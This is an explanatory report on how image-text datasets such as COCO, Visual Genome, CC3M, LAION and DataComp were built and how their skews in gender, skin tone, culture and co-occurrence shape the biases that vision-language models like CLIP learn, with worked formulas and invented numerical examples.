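# How image-text datasets bias what vision-language models learn

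## What vision-language models learn from image-text pairs, and what bias means here

A vision-language model is a neural network that relates images to text. Some match photographs to written descriptions, while others write captions or answer questions about a picture. They learn mostly from image-text pairs, each consisting of an image and a caption or other attached text. Annotators wrote the captions in some collections by hand. For the largest collections, software gathers images from web pages along with their alt-text, which is the description a page supplies for an image.

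Every image-text dataset contains some people, places and objects more often than others, and some appear mainly together. A model can learn these patterns while it learns to recognise things. Researchers call the result bias, a word that covers several different faults. How a skew in the pairs affects the model depends on the training procedure.

### Two encoders and one loss

The best-known procedure is OpenAI's CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training). In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers. Image and text embeddings have the same number of entries, so they can be compared directly, usually by cosine similarity. This is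 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Training works through the pairs in batches. In a batch of $N$ pairs, write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity of image $i$ and text $j$. There are $N^2$ such similarities, and only the $N$ with $i=j$ belong to true pairs. The contrastive loss, which training tries to lower, is

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right)$$

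The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right text for image $i$, out of the $N$ texts in the batch. The second is the probability of the right image for text $i$. The temperature $\tau$, which the model also learns, controls how much a small difference in similarity affects these probabilities.

Take an invented batch of three pairs, with $\tau=0.1$ and these similarities part-way through training:

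| Image | "Pilot before take-off" | "Nurse on the night shift" | "Dog on the beach" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man in a cockpit | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Woman in a hospital ward | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Dog on sand | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

For the photograph of the man in the cockpit, the pilot, nurse and dog captions get probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss averaged over all rows and columns is 0.34, compared with 1.10 if the model gave every option equal probability. The next training step pulls the photograph towards the pilot caption in proportion to 0.33, the difference between 0.67 and 1, and pushes it away from the nurse and dog captions in proportion to 0.24 and 0.09.

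The formula contains only similarities between whole images and whole texts, so the change can come from any feature of the photograph, such as the instrument panel, the uniform, the man's face or the grain of the camera. The man's face helps distinguish this photograph from the one that belongs to the nurse caption, which shows a woman. A batch with a woman in the cockpit would have the opposite effect. Over millions of batches, these effects settle at a level that reflects how often each feature and each word occur together, whether or not they are otherwise related. For example, if many images of women come with derogatory text, CLIP learns to associate images of women with negative sentiment, as Girrbach and colleagues (2025) explain in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*.

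There is an exact version of this argument. Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, restate a result about the loss in the limit of very large batches. It reaches its minimum when the scaled similarity of an image $x$ and a text $y$ equals

$$\ln\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}+\text{constant}$$

The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. Suppose men appear in 40% of images, women in another 40%, and the word "pilot" in 1% of captions. If 0.8% of pairs combine a man with "pilot" and 0.2% combine a woman with it, the values are $\ln 2=0.69$ for men and $\ln 0.5=-0.69$ for women. The exponential in the loss turns that gap into a factor of four. This example uses single features, while the theorem concerns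 whole images and texts, and Uesaka and colleagues note that encoders that produce one vector per input may be unable to reach the optimum. Still, a model that rates a plain portrait of a man as closer to "pilot" than a plain portrait of a woman may do so because that minimises the loss, in which case better optimisation would not remove the difference.

### From similarities to labels, and to other systems

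A trained CLIP model can label images with no further training, which is known as zero-shot classification. The user writes each candidate label into a short prompt such as "a photo of a dog", the text encoder embeds the prompts, and the label whose embedding is most similar to the image's embedding wins:

$$\hat{y}(x)=\arg\max_{k}\; s\big(x,\ \text{"a photo of a [label } k\text{]"}\big)$$

The method always returns one of the labels it is given, so if the only labels are "man" and "woman", it labels a picture of an empty road as one or the other.

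Irrelevant objects in an image affect these labels. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, pasted small pictures of a second object into photographs. CLIP's accuracy on the main object was about 10 percentage points lower when the two objects rarely appeared together in training captions than when they often did, even though the added picture was at most a tenth of the size of the original.

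Most people encounter these encoders inside other systems. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes the dominant design for multimodal assistants, in which a connector translates the output of a CLIP-like image encoder into vectors that a language model can process. Captioners can use the same design. SigLIP 2 is a common choice of encoder, and its versions took the top places in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). It belongs to a family of models that score each image-text combination separately as a match or a mismatch. Among image generators, DALL-E 2 produced pictures from CLIP image embeddings (*Image Generation Models*, 2026), whereas Stable Diffusion processes its prompt with CLIP's text encoder. In *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable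 Diffusion*, Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg (2025) trained simple regressions to predict human ratings of objects from Stable Diffusion's internal states. The ratings were easiest to predict from the last layers of the CLIP text encoder, which suggests that the rest of the system mostly renders CLIP's interpretation of the prompt.

The design is changing in both image generators and assistants. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 combined CLIP with T5, a text-only model, and FLUX.2 moved to large language models (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026, *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*). Among assistants, Kimi K3 trains its image encoder from scratch along with the language model, and Gemma-4 12B and Inkling have no separate encoder. Models without an encoder can still be trained on image-text pairs. For a controlled comparison in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*,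 Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained all their multimodal models, with and without encoders, on web images whose captions another model had rewritten. Those models learn to predict the words of a caption from the image, so what they learn also depends on which words tend to accompany which images.

The evidence is mixed on whether an encoder's bias carries over into a larger system built on it. Qu and Xie found that LLaVA, an assistant built on CLIP, was 15 points less accurate on open-ended questions whose concepts rarely occur together in the training captions than on those whose concepts often do. Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, built captioners and question-answering systems on 29 CLIP models and found no consistent correlation between the social bias of a CLIP model and that of the system built on it. The first study measured accuracy and the second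 measured social bias, so the results can both be true, but knowing that an encoder is biased is not enough to predict that a system built on it will be.

### Four things called bias

Researchers use "bias" for at least four properties of a dataset or a model. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study of balancing training data, formally defines two of them.

**Representation bias** concerns how common each group is. Let $s_k$ be 1 if an example belongs to group $k$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\pi_k$ be the share that group ought to have. For a collection $\mathcal{D}$, representation bias is the largest deviation from the target:

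$$\max_{k}\,\big|\pi_k-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[s_k]\big|$$

If the target is half men and half women, and 80% of the images show men and 20% women, the bias is 0.3. Groups may overlap, so one calculation can cover gender, age and skin tone together. Annotators or classifiers normally assign the group labels based on appearance, which is why the term "perceived gender" is used.

For a model, the same formula applies to its output. Let $f_k(x)$ be the probability that the model assigns to group $k$ for input $x$. Model representation bias is

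$$\max_{k}\,\big|\pi_k-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[f_k(x)]\big|$$

Suppose a model must choose between "man" and "woman" for a thousand pictures with no people in them, and its average probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38. Against a target of one half each, its bias is 0.12. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues justify the even target by the principle of indifference, under which a model should favour neither group when the image contains no evidence for either. Because bias is calculated from average probabilities, opposite errors cancel. A model that answered "man" with certainty for every lorry and "woman" with certainty for every kitchen could score zero if the test set had as many kitchens as lorries.

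**Association bias** concerns what goes with a group. Let $y_r$ be 1 if an example carries label $r$, say an occupation. In a collection, association bias is the largest difference in how often a label occurs inside and outside a group:

$$\max_{k,r}\,\big|\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[y_r\mid s_k=1]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[y_r\mid s_k=0]\big|$$

Suppose a dataset has 500 images of men, 40 of them pilots, and 500 of women, 10 of them pilots. The rates are 8% and 2%, and if no other occupation has a wider gap, the bias is 0.06. Because this measure is a difference, not a ratio, rare labels have little effect on it. If pilots were a hundred times rarer, male pilots would still outnumber female pilots four to one, but the bias would be 0.0006.

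The model version puts the model's probability for the label, $f_r(x)$, in place of the label itself:

$$\max_{k,r}\,\big|\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[f_r(x)\mid s_k=1]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[f_r(x)\mid s_k=0]\big|$$

If a model gives "pilot" an average probability of 0.15 on photographs of men and 0.05 on photographs of women, the bias is 0.10. How to interpret this gap depends on the test images. If more of the men than the women are in cockpits, even a perfect classifier would show a gap. The gap is much harder to justify on cropped faces, which contain no evidence of occupation.

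A collection can be free of one of these biases and full of the other. Here are two invented collections of a thousand images each, with equal shares as the target:

| | Collection A | Collection B |
|---|---|---|
| Men / women | 500 / 500 | 800 / 200 |
| Pilots among the men | 100 (20%) | 80 (10%) |
| Pilots among the women | 0 | 20 (10%) |
| Representation bias | 0 | 0.3 |
| Association bias | 0.2 | 0 |

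Collection A has a balanced number of men and women overall but no female pilots. In Collection B, gender and occupation are statistically independent, but a search for pilots would return four men for every woman because the whole collection has that ratio. Removing the association between gender and occupation therefore does not guarantee balanced search results.

A **spurious correlation** is one in which a cue predicts a label in the training data but isn't part of what the label means. For example, if a dataset has 450 photographs of cows on grass, 50 of cows on sand, 450 of camels on sand and 50 of camels on grass, a classifier that uses only the ground gets 90% of them right but fails on every cow on sand and every camel on grass. Qu and Xie cite earlier work that found CLIP models susceptible to this with wildlife in likely and unlikely settings. The harm is error on images where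 the cue predicts the wrong label, and it need not involve a social group.

The terms overlap, and researchers use them differently. Ramos, Hirota and colleagues use "spurious correlations" for links between demographic groups and a model's outputs, which this report calls association bias, and they also count a difference in accuracy between groups as bias. The two phenomena can also contribute to each other. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues describe how a model might still link pilots with men after someone removes that link from the data, because cockpits resemble machines, and machines may appear with men elsewhere in the data. Finding no association bias on a list of occupations is therefore weak evidence about associations that run through things not on the list.

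A **dataset signature** is any regularity that lets a classifier tell which collection an image came from. It may be in the content, such as a surplus of product shots, or in how the images were captured or processed. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) showed that the similarity between image embeddings from visual encoders partly reflects JPEG compression and camera model. Two collections could therefore have the same scenes and captions, with identical representation and association bias, and still be easy to tell apart because their makers compressed the files differently. Such a signature is harmless by itself, but it becomes a spurious correlation if, say, most pictures of one disease come from one hospital's camera.

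### Unbiased compared with what

Computing representation bias requires choosing $\pi$, the desirable distribution, which Alabdulmohsin and colleagues deliberately leave open because it varies with the context. The choice can determine whether a group counts as underrepresented or overrepresented. Suppose that women make up 10% of a country's pilots and 20% of the pilots in photographs on the web, and that a collection of pilot photographs also contains 20% women. The collection has a bias of 0.3 relative to equal shares, with women underrepresented, but a bias of 0.1 relative to the workforce, with women overrepresented. It has no bias relative to photographs on the web.

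Each target suits some purpose. Equal shares make sense for a picture search that should not suggest who can hold a job. The workforce is the natural comparison for describing a profession as it is, though one must still choose the country and year. The web is the right comparison for auditing a filter, because it isolates what the filter changed, but a collection that matches the web also has the web's faults. Counting can show how far a collection is from each target, but choosing the target is a value judgement, and anyone who reports a single bias score has already made it. Ramos, Hirota and colleagues use two targets, scoring one measure against equal performance for every group and another against each group's share of the test images.

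Association bias also depends on a choice, even though its formula contains no $\pi$, because somebody has to decide which labels should show zero difference. Few people would want that for "father" and "mother", and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues note that a model blind to gender could not tell those captions apart. They do not say which associations are acceptable, and they concede that fairness "cannot be reduced to statistical metrics".

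## How COCO, Visual Genome, CC3M and the web-scale collections were built, and what they contain

COCO and Visual Genome contain photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, with descriptions written by paid workers. CC3M, LAION and WebLI contain images and alt-text from web pages, filtered by rules that discarded most of what was collected. Some of the skews in these collections come from how the images and text were selected, and others were already present on Flickr or the web.

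### COCO: everyday scenes from Flickr

In *Microsoft COCO*, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) introduced COCO (Common Objects in Context), a dataset for training and testing software that locates objects in photographs. They suspected that existing systems did fairly well on iconic images, such as a bicycle in profile in the centre of the frame, but struggled with objects that were partly hidden or surrounded by clutter. They therefore wanted ordinary scenes with several objects.

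COCO's creators first chose which objects to include. They started with the categories of an older collection, PASCAL VOC, and added frequent words for visible things. They also asked several children aged four to eight to name every object they saw indoors and outdoors. The researchers scored the resulting 272 candidates from 1 to 5, based on how common and useful each was and how much variety it added. They kept every PASCAL category, dropped other candidates for which 5,000 examples would be hard to find, and tried to balance the numbers of categories in groups such as animals, vehicles and furniture. The final list has 91 categories, all of them countable things such as dogs and chairs, and excludes sky, grass and streets.

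COCO's photographs came from Flickr searches for pairs of objects. A search for "dog" tends to return iconic images, in which the dog is large and centred, whereas "dog + car" returned scenes that usually contained other things too. Other searches combined objects with 40 types of scene, such as rooms and streets. COCO includes at most five photos that one person took within a short time. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, removed the remaining iconic images. COCO contains 328,000 images, with an average of 7.7 labelled objects each. Only 10% of them show a single category of object, compared with over 60% in PASCAL and in ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled images.

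This search method changes how often objects appear together. Suppose that 1% of the dog photographs on Flickr include a car. If a tenth of a collection's dog photographs come from the search "dog + car", and all of those include a car, then about 11% of the collection's dog photographs include one. These numbers are invented, but the method inflates the rate for any pair on the search list, so COCO's co-occurrence rates are poor estimates of those on Flickr, let alone in the world.

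The list of objects also limits what an auditor can check. Lin and colleagues outlined 80 of the 91 categories for the 2014 release. They left out hats, shoes and eyeglasses because there were too many of them. Anyone who uses these outlines to test which objects go with men and which with women will miss three of the categories more likely to show a difference. People account for nearly 270,000 of the 886,000 outlined objects in the 2014 training and validation images, or about 30%.

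Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) collected COCO's captions separately. In *Microsoft COCO Captions*, they describe paying Mechanical Turk workers, who worked independently, to write five captions for each image. They asked the workers to describe all the important parts of the scene in at least eight words and to leave out unimportant details. They also told them not to guess what had happened before, what would happen next or what someone might be saying, and not to give people proper names. By early 2015 they had just over a million captions.

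A caption writer who doesn't use names has to choose a general word for each person. One sample caption describes a baseball scene with "the man at bat" and "the umpire". It gives the batter's gender but identifies the umpire only by role, although both people are visible, so a count of the words "man" and "woman" in COCO captions would include the batter and miss the umpire.

### What caption writers leave out

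Reporting bias is the difference between what is visible in an image and what people mention. Chen and colleagues estimated its size with a simple model of how people choose words. Let $q$ be the share of images that contain a given object, such as an elephant, and let $p$ be the probability that a writer uses the word "elephant" when an image contains one. The model assumes that writers work independently and never use the word when there is no elephant.

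Take $k$ captions for each image and collect one more. On average, $kpq$ of the original captions per image contain the word. For $kp^2q$ of them, the additional caption contains it too. The ratio is

$$\frac{kp^2q}{kpq}=p$$

The researchers could therefore use the captions alone to estimate how often people mention a thing, without checking which images contained it. The estimates were high for nouns such as "elephant" and "tennis" and lower for verbs and adjectives. For example, writers used "bright" very inconsistently. Chen and colleagues say the figures are low because people are less likely to describe the attributes of objects, and when they do, they may choose a synonym.

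Collecting five captions per image catches most things that writers often mention, but misses many that they rarely mention. If each writer independently mentions a thing with probability $p$, the probability that all five omit it is $(1-p)^5$. That is 1 in 100,000 at $p=0.9$ and 3% at $p=0.5$. At $p=0.1$ it is 59%, so most images that contain the thing have no caption that mentions it.

The estimates are probably too high, because the model uses one value of $p$ for every image. Suppose half of the elephants are so prominent that everybody mentions them, and the other half are toys on a distant shelf that nobody mentions. The method cannot detect the toys, because images in which nobody mentions the elephant add nothing to either count, so the ratio comes out as 1 when the true average is 0.5.

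People tend to mention what they find unusual, and this reporting bias can reverse an association. Suppose 100 photographs of sheep show 90 white sheep and 10 black ones. If caption writers mention the colour of a white sheep 5% of the time and that of a black sheep 60% of the time, an average of 4.5 captions will contain "white" and 6 will contain "black". Judging by the captions, black sheep would seem more common. *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (Misra et al., 2016) addresses this by training a model to predict separately whether a thing is visible and whether a person would mention it.

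The same habit affects descriptions of people. In *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (2016), Emiel van Miltenburg found that paid workers captioning another collection of Flickr photographs tended to mention the ethnicity of black and Asian babies but rarely that of white babies. A model that learns from such captions has plenty of evidence about which images go with "Asian" but little about "white". Counting ethnic terms in the captions would also misrepresent who is in the photographs.

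### Visual Genome and the Flickr photographs behind it

Visual Genome was created partly because COCO's captions describe so little of each scene. In *Visual Genome*, Krishna, Zhu and colleagues (2016) cite three COCO captions for scenes with an elephant, all of which describe the elephant and leave out nearly everything else. They wanted descriptions of the rest of the scene too, including how its objects relate to one another.

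Visual Genome uses all 108,249 images that were in both COCO and YFCC100M, a collection of Flickr uploads under Creative Commons licences, which let photographers permit reuse. Its selection of images therefore reflects COCO's object list and paired searches, so a skew that appears in both COCO and Visual Genome counts as one finding.

For Visual Genome, the first worker to see an image drew three boxes on it and wrote a short phrase describing the contents of each. Later workers saw some of the existing phrases and each added three more, until the image had about 50. Software rejected any phrase that was too similar to an earlier one for the same image, or to one of the 100 most common phrases in the whole collection. Other workers then listed the objects in each phrase, their attributes and the relations between them. From "woman in shorts is standing behind the man", for example, they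 extracted three objects (woman, shorts and man), the attribute "standing", and the relations *in(woman, shorts)* and *behind(woman, man)*. Three more workers checked most of the annotations, and a majority had to agree that each was correct. The average image had about 21 objects and 18 relations.

Krishna and colleagues had tried asking for relations directly, but workers mostly supplied easy ones such as *wearing(man, shirt)*. The ban on common phrases also guarded against easy answers, by stopping "sky is blue" from dominating the collection. Whereas COCO's writers mention what is prominent, Visual Genome's rules favour whatever nobody has mentioned yet, so the frequency of a phrase in Visual Genome is a poor guide to the frequency of the thing it describes.

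More than 33,000 workers contributed to Visual Genome, and 93% of the contributions came from the United States. Most workers were between 25 and 34 years old, and 54% were men. Krishna and colleagues did not test whether the workers' demographics affected the descriptions.

Visual Genome's images are skewed toward sport. Skiing is the most common type, with 2,612 images, followed by ballplayers and rackets. The researchers attribute this to the source of the images. More specifically, the skew follows from COCO's list of object categories, which was drawn up for another purpose. The list includes skis, baseball bats, tennis rackets, skateboards and surfboards, and Lin and colleagues searched Flickr for such objects by name.

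The other skew concerns gender. "Man" occurs about 24,000 times as an object, "person" 17,000 times and "woman" 11,000 times. That is 2.2 men for every woman, but the true ratio depends on the gender of those labeled "person". Women would make up 21% of the total if every "person" were a man, and 54% if every "person" were a woman. Gender is harder to count by meaning than by word, because Krishna and colleagues linked each object to an entry in WordNet, a database of word senses, and in their example "man" is linked to the sense that covers any human being.

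The Visual Genome paper also looks for groups of attributes that describe the same objects. One group, which it interprets as the common traits of the collection's skateboarders, consists of "athletic", "young", "fit", "skateboarding", "focused", "teenager", "male", "skinny" and "happy". This resembles a stereotype, but two attributes counted as linked if they described the same object even once, so the group doesn't show how strongly skateboarding is associated with being male in the collection.

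Both collections reflect the habits of Flickr's users. For *YFCC100M*, Thomee, Elizalde and colleagues (2015) gathered 99.2 million photos and 0.8 million videos that people had uploaded between 2004 and 2014, with their titles, descriptions and tags. They filtered lightly, excluding items that users had marked as screenshots or "other". They took as many videos and photos with map coordinates as they could, and filled the remaining half with a random selection of Flickr's Creative Commons photos.

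Thomee and colleagues conclude that Creative Commons licensing attracts a particular group of photographers. The 25 most common cameras in YFCC100M are mostly single-lens reflex models, which serious photographers use, whereas the most popular cameras on Flickr at the time were iPhones. Because cameras leave traces in image files, this skew could make the dataset identifiable from its images. A few users also contributed far more photos than the rest. *Large-Scale Deep Learning on the YFCC100M Dataset* (2015) reports that 578,268 users supplied the photos, an average of 172 each, but that a single photographer supplied about 200,000 street scenes.

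Thomee and colleagues compared YFCC100M with a random sample of 100 million public Flickr items under any licence. The frequencies of visual concepts, cameras, dates and countries differed by 0.02 percentage points on average. This average would be small even if many rare items were twice as common in one set as in the other, because with 1,570 visual concepts and 249 territories, most frequencies are tiny. The largest difference was in the share of videos from the United States, which was 46.2% in YFCC100M and 42.7% in the random sample. Both figures are far above the country's share of the world's population, so the skew towards the United States comes mostly from Flickr and only slightly from how YFCC100M's items were selected.

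### CC3M: alt-text after heavy filtering

Paying for captions limits a collection to a few hundred thousand images. Sharma, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Conceptual Captions*, avoided the cost by using alt-text. They started with over 5 billion images from about a billion English web pages and ended with 3.3 million image-text pairs, which is why the collection goes by the name CC3M. Software did all the selecting, in the following order:

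| Stage | What a pair needed to pass | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Image | JPEG format, both sides over 400 pixels, neither side more than twice the other, no alarm from pornography or profanity detectors | Discards over 65% |
| Text | At least one noun, one article or similar word, and one preposition; a capital letter at the start; no very rare words, heavy repetition or strong sentiment | Passes about 3% |
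| Image and text | At least one word in the text that matches a label from an image classifier | Discards about 60% |
| Rewriting | A sentence that is still long enough and consistent after the removal of names, dates and places | Discards about 20% |
| Frequency | Only types of thing that occur more than 100 times | Keeps about 55% |

CC3M's text rules reject alt-text such as "Ferrari dice" because it contains no article or preposition. Every word also had to appear at least five times in the English Wikipedia, which disadvantages slang and words from other languages. Another rule removes captions with very positive or very negative sentiment. This should reduce abusive text, but it also makes CC3M a poor source for measuring how often abuse accompanies images of a given group on the web.

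The matching rule depended on what Google's image classifier could recognise at the time. The classifier gave most images between 5 and 20 labels from a very large vocabulary. If it failed to recognise a garment or a dish, a correct caption might have no word that matched a label, and the pair would be discarded. Sharma and colleagues did not measure whether this happened more often for some countries or groups.

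The rewriting stage sets CC3M apart from the other collections. Most of the remaining alt-text contained proper names, which are very hard for a captioning model to learn to predict. The researchers used software to find each name, looked it up in the Google Knowledge Graph, a database of people, places and things, and replaced it with the general term given there. One alt-text named Harrison Ford and Calista Flockhart at the premiere of *Hollywood Homicide* in Deauville, France, and gave a date in 2003. Its caption in CC3M is "actors attend the premiere at festival". Another alt-text described a Pakistani worker clearing debris in Balakot, and its caption says "a worker" and omits the nationality and place. *Conceptual Captions*, Google Research's announcement of the dataset, gives another example, in which "Italian cuisine" became "cuisine".

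These changes remove some associations from the text and create others. CC3M captions rarely name a nationality or a city, so a model trained on them has less opportunity to link the appearance of a person or a street with a country. The images have not changed, however, and an image of a street in Balakot is still paired with words such as "worker" and "debris". This link remains in the data, although a search of the captions for "Pakistan" will no longer find it because the country's name has been removed.

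The new terms describe facts that may not be visible. The word "actor" comes from a database entry, so it would appear in the caption whether Harrison Ford was at a premiere, in a car or at a supermarket. A model can only reduce its loss on such pairs by associating the word with whatever the photographs share, which could be evening dress and red carpets but also the age, skin colour and build of famous people. The general terms can also hide gender. In Google's announcement, "Former Miss World Priyanka Chopra" became "actor", so a count of gendered words would miss her, although the original alt-text made her gender clear.

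In a sample of about 4,000 pairs from the test set, a majority of three annotators rated 90.3% of the captions as good. The annotators judged whether a caption suited its image, so the test could not detect the loss of a nationality from a caption like "a worker helps to clear the debris", which still suits its image.

### CC12M, and what the filters had removed

Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues (2021) thought CC3M's rules were too strict for training general models, so they relaxed them in *Conceptual 12M*. Images could be slightly more elongated, and captions could be 3 to 256 words long and no longer needed a preposition. A word in the caption still had to match the image classifier's labels. They kept places, dates and numbers but replaced people's names with a placeholder to protect privacy, which changed about a quarter of the captions. The new collection, CC12M, had 12.4 million pairs.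 Quality fell, with two annotators judging 76.6% of 100 captions to be a good fit.

Comparing the two collections reveals what the stricter rules had cost. CC12M is 3.7 times as large as CC3M, so a word that the rules had not affected should occur roughly four times as often, or perhaps eight times as often because captions are twice as long. Changpinyo and colleagues list words that grew far more:

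| Word | Occurrences in CC3M | Occurrences in CC12M |
|---|---|---|
| jellyfish | 456 | 2,901 |
| durian | 61 | 552 |
| sumo | 1 | 661 |
| mehndi | 3 | 9,218 |
| Zanzibar | 0 | 1,138 |
| Chevrolet | 1 | 12,181 |

"Jellyfish" and "durian" became more common by about as much as the extra text would predict. "Mehndi", the South Asian art of decorating skin with henna, became 3,000 times as common. CC3M's rewriting stage deliberately removed names, including Zanzibar and Chevrolet. Mehndi and sumo are not names, and were probably removed by the rules on rare words, sentence form or minimum frequency. These examples show that rules with no reference to culture can almost erase a cultural practice from a collection, but they don't show how often this happened, because the researchers chose them to illustrate their point.

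Changpinyo and colleagues also looked for social bias by examining the words that appear near terms for gender, age, race and ethnicity. They reported "no large biases" but called the study preliminary. The evidence is weak because they examined only the text. A quarter of the captions have a placeholder where a name had been, and a caption such as "doctor with a patient" doesn't specify either person's gender, age, race or ethnicity. The check could also miss a large difference in the number of men and women if both appear near similar words.

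### From millions of pairs to billions

The largest collections use fewer grammar rules and rely more on a trained model to judge whether an image and its text belong together. CLIP's training data follows an earlier design. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), OpenAI searched for text that matched one of about 500,000 queries and took at most 20,000 pairs for each. The cap kept the most popular subjects from dominating the data, but the average query supplied only 800 pairs, so many subjects must have remained far rarer than others. OpenAI never released the data, and most attempts to reproduce CLIP have used the LAION collections instead.

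Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) built *LAION-400M* from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, by extracting every image that had alt-text. They dropped images under 5 kilobytes, texts under five characters, and duplicates. In the next step, called CLIP-score filtering, they used CLIP to embed each image and its text, and discarded every pair with a cosine similarity below 0.3, a threshold they chose by inspecting examples. They distributed the remaining 413 million pairs as a list of web addresses, not as image files.

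The larger LAION-5B followed a similar procedure. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of whom such filters exclude, reports that the pool held 50 billion pairs before CLIP-score filtering, of which 5.85 billion remained. CLIP and a few simple rules rejected about eight pairs for every one kept. A model trained on LAION learns from pairs that an earlier model scored as good matches, so the earlier model's weaknesses can affect the new one even if the two share no training data.

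Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) built CommonPool for *DataComp* because they wanted to compare filters and needed a pool that such filters had not already narrowed. They found about 88 billion pairs of image addresses and alt-text in Common Crawl archives from 2014 to 2022, tried to download some 40 billion of the images, and succeeded with 16.8 billion. They used classifiers to remove the 19% flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe, then removed images that nearly matched ones in their test sets. Finally, they drew 12.8 billion pairs at random and blurred the faces. CommonPool is the least selected of these collections, but it still contains only images that had alt-text and were still online. Blurring the faces protects privacy but makes it harder for auditors to label who is in the images.

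DataComp-1B is the most successful subset that Gadre and colleagues found. They kept English captions of sufficient length, sorted the images into 100,000 groups by similarity, and retained only the groups closest to images in ImageNet. From these they took the pairs that were also among the 30% with the highest CLIP scores. That left 1.4 billion pairs, 11% of the pool. A model trained on them reached 79.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 72.3% for the unfiltered pool. Some improvement on ImageNet is expected because the filter selects images that resemble it, but the average over 38 tests rose as well. The filter also made subjects absent from ImageNet less likely to be selected.

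WebLI, Google's counterpart, differs mainly in its range of languages. For *PaLI*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022) gathered 10 billion images with 12 billion alt-texts in 109 languages, and used software to read any writing visible in the images. They trained their model, also called PaLI, on only the top-scoring 10% of pairs. *PaLI* reports a long tail of languages with few examples each. Still, a collection that accepts alt-text in Swahili or Thai can include images that an English-only rule would exclude regardless of what they show.

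| Collection | Size | Source of images | Text | Main selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 328,000 images | Flickr searches for pairs of objects | Five captions per image by paid writers | 91 object categories; no iconic images |
| Visual Genome | 108,249 images | Overlap of COCO and YFCC100M | About 42 to 50 short phrases per image by paid writers | No repeated or very common phrases |
| YFCC100M | 99.2 million photos, 0.8 million videos | Flickr uploads, 2004–2014 | Users' titles, descriptions and tags | Creative Commons licence; preference for map coordinates |
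| CC3M | 3.3 million pairs | English web pages | Alt-text with names replaced | Image, grammar, matching and frequency rules |
| CC12M | 12.4 million pairs | Web pages | Alt-text with a placeholder for people's names | Looser version of CC3M's rules |
| LAION-400M | 413 million pairs | Common Crawl | Alt-text | CLIP similarity of at least 0.3 |
| CommonPool | 12.8 billion pairs | Common Crawl, 2014–2022 | Alt-text | Unsafe content removed; faces blurred |
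| DataComp-1B | 1.4 billion pairs | CommonPool | English alt-text | Resemblance to ImageNet; top 30% by CLIP score |
| WebLI | 10 billion images | Public web | Alt-text in 109 languages, plus writing in images | Top 10% of pairs used for PaLI |

### Counting who is in the pictures

Captions don't reliably record who appears in a collection, so several groups of researchers have examined the images themselves. Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) had crowd workers label the perceived gender and skin colour of 28,315 people in COCO for *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*. Lighter-skinned people outnumbered darker-skinned people by 7.5 to 1, and men outnumbered women by 2 to 1. If the target is equal shares of men and women, the gender ratio gives a representation bias of about 0.17, because men's share is two-thirds instead of one-half.

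Lin and colleagues never searched for people of a particular gender or skin colour, so these ratios have indirect causes. One obvious cause is who uses Flickr and what they photograph. Another may be COCO's list of objects. If men appear in most photographs of baseball bats and skateboards, searching for those objects brings in more men. The labels alone cannot separate these two explanations, but researchers could do so by comparing COCO with a random sample of Flickr photographs that contain people.

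In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023) had annotators label the people in part of CC3M by age, gender, skin tone, ethnicity, emotion and activity. Men and people with lighter skin were again in the majority. The web pages CC3M was collected from have little to do with Flickr, so COCO's skews are less likely to be due only to one website or one list of objects. Girrbach and colleagues have since labelled all of LAION-400M in a similar way, using software instead of human annotators.

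Questions and answers can also be skewed. *Gender and Racial Bias in Visual Question Answering Datasets* (Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia, 2022) examined five collections, including the 1.8 million questions that workers wrote for Visual Genome. Answers to questions about women were distributed very differently from answers to questions about men, and some matched gender stereotypes. This association bias may arise because the photographs show men and women doing different things, or because the workers asked different questions about similar photographs. A model trained on such data could guess an answer from the person's gender without examining the rest of the image.

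These counts cannot show that a model has learned the skew, and the same count can affect different models differently. The invented Collection B has 800 men and 200 women, with the same share of pilots in each group. The pointwise mutual information between "pilot" and either gender is therefore zero, so a CLIP model that minimised its loss perfectly would give "pilot" the same score for a man as for a woman, despite the four-to-one imbalance.

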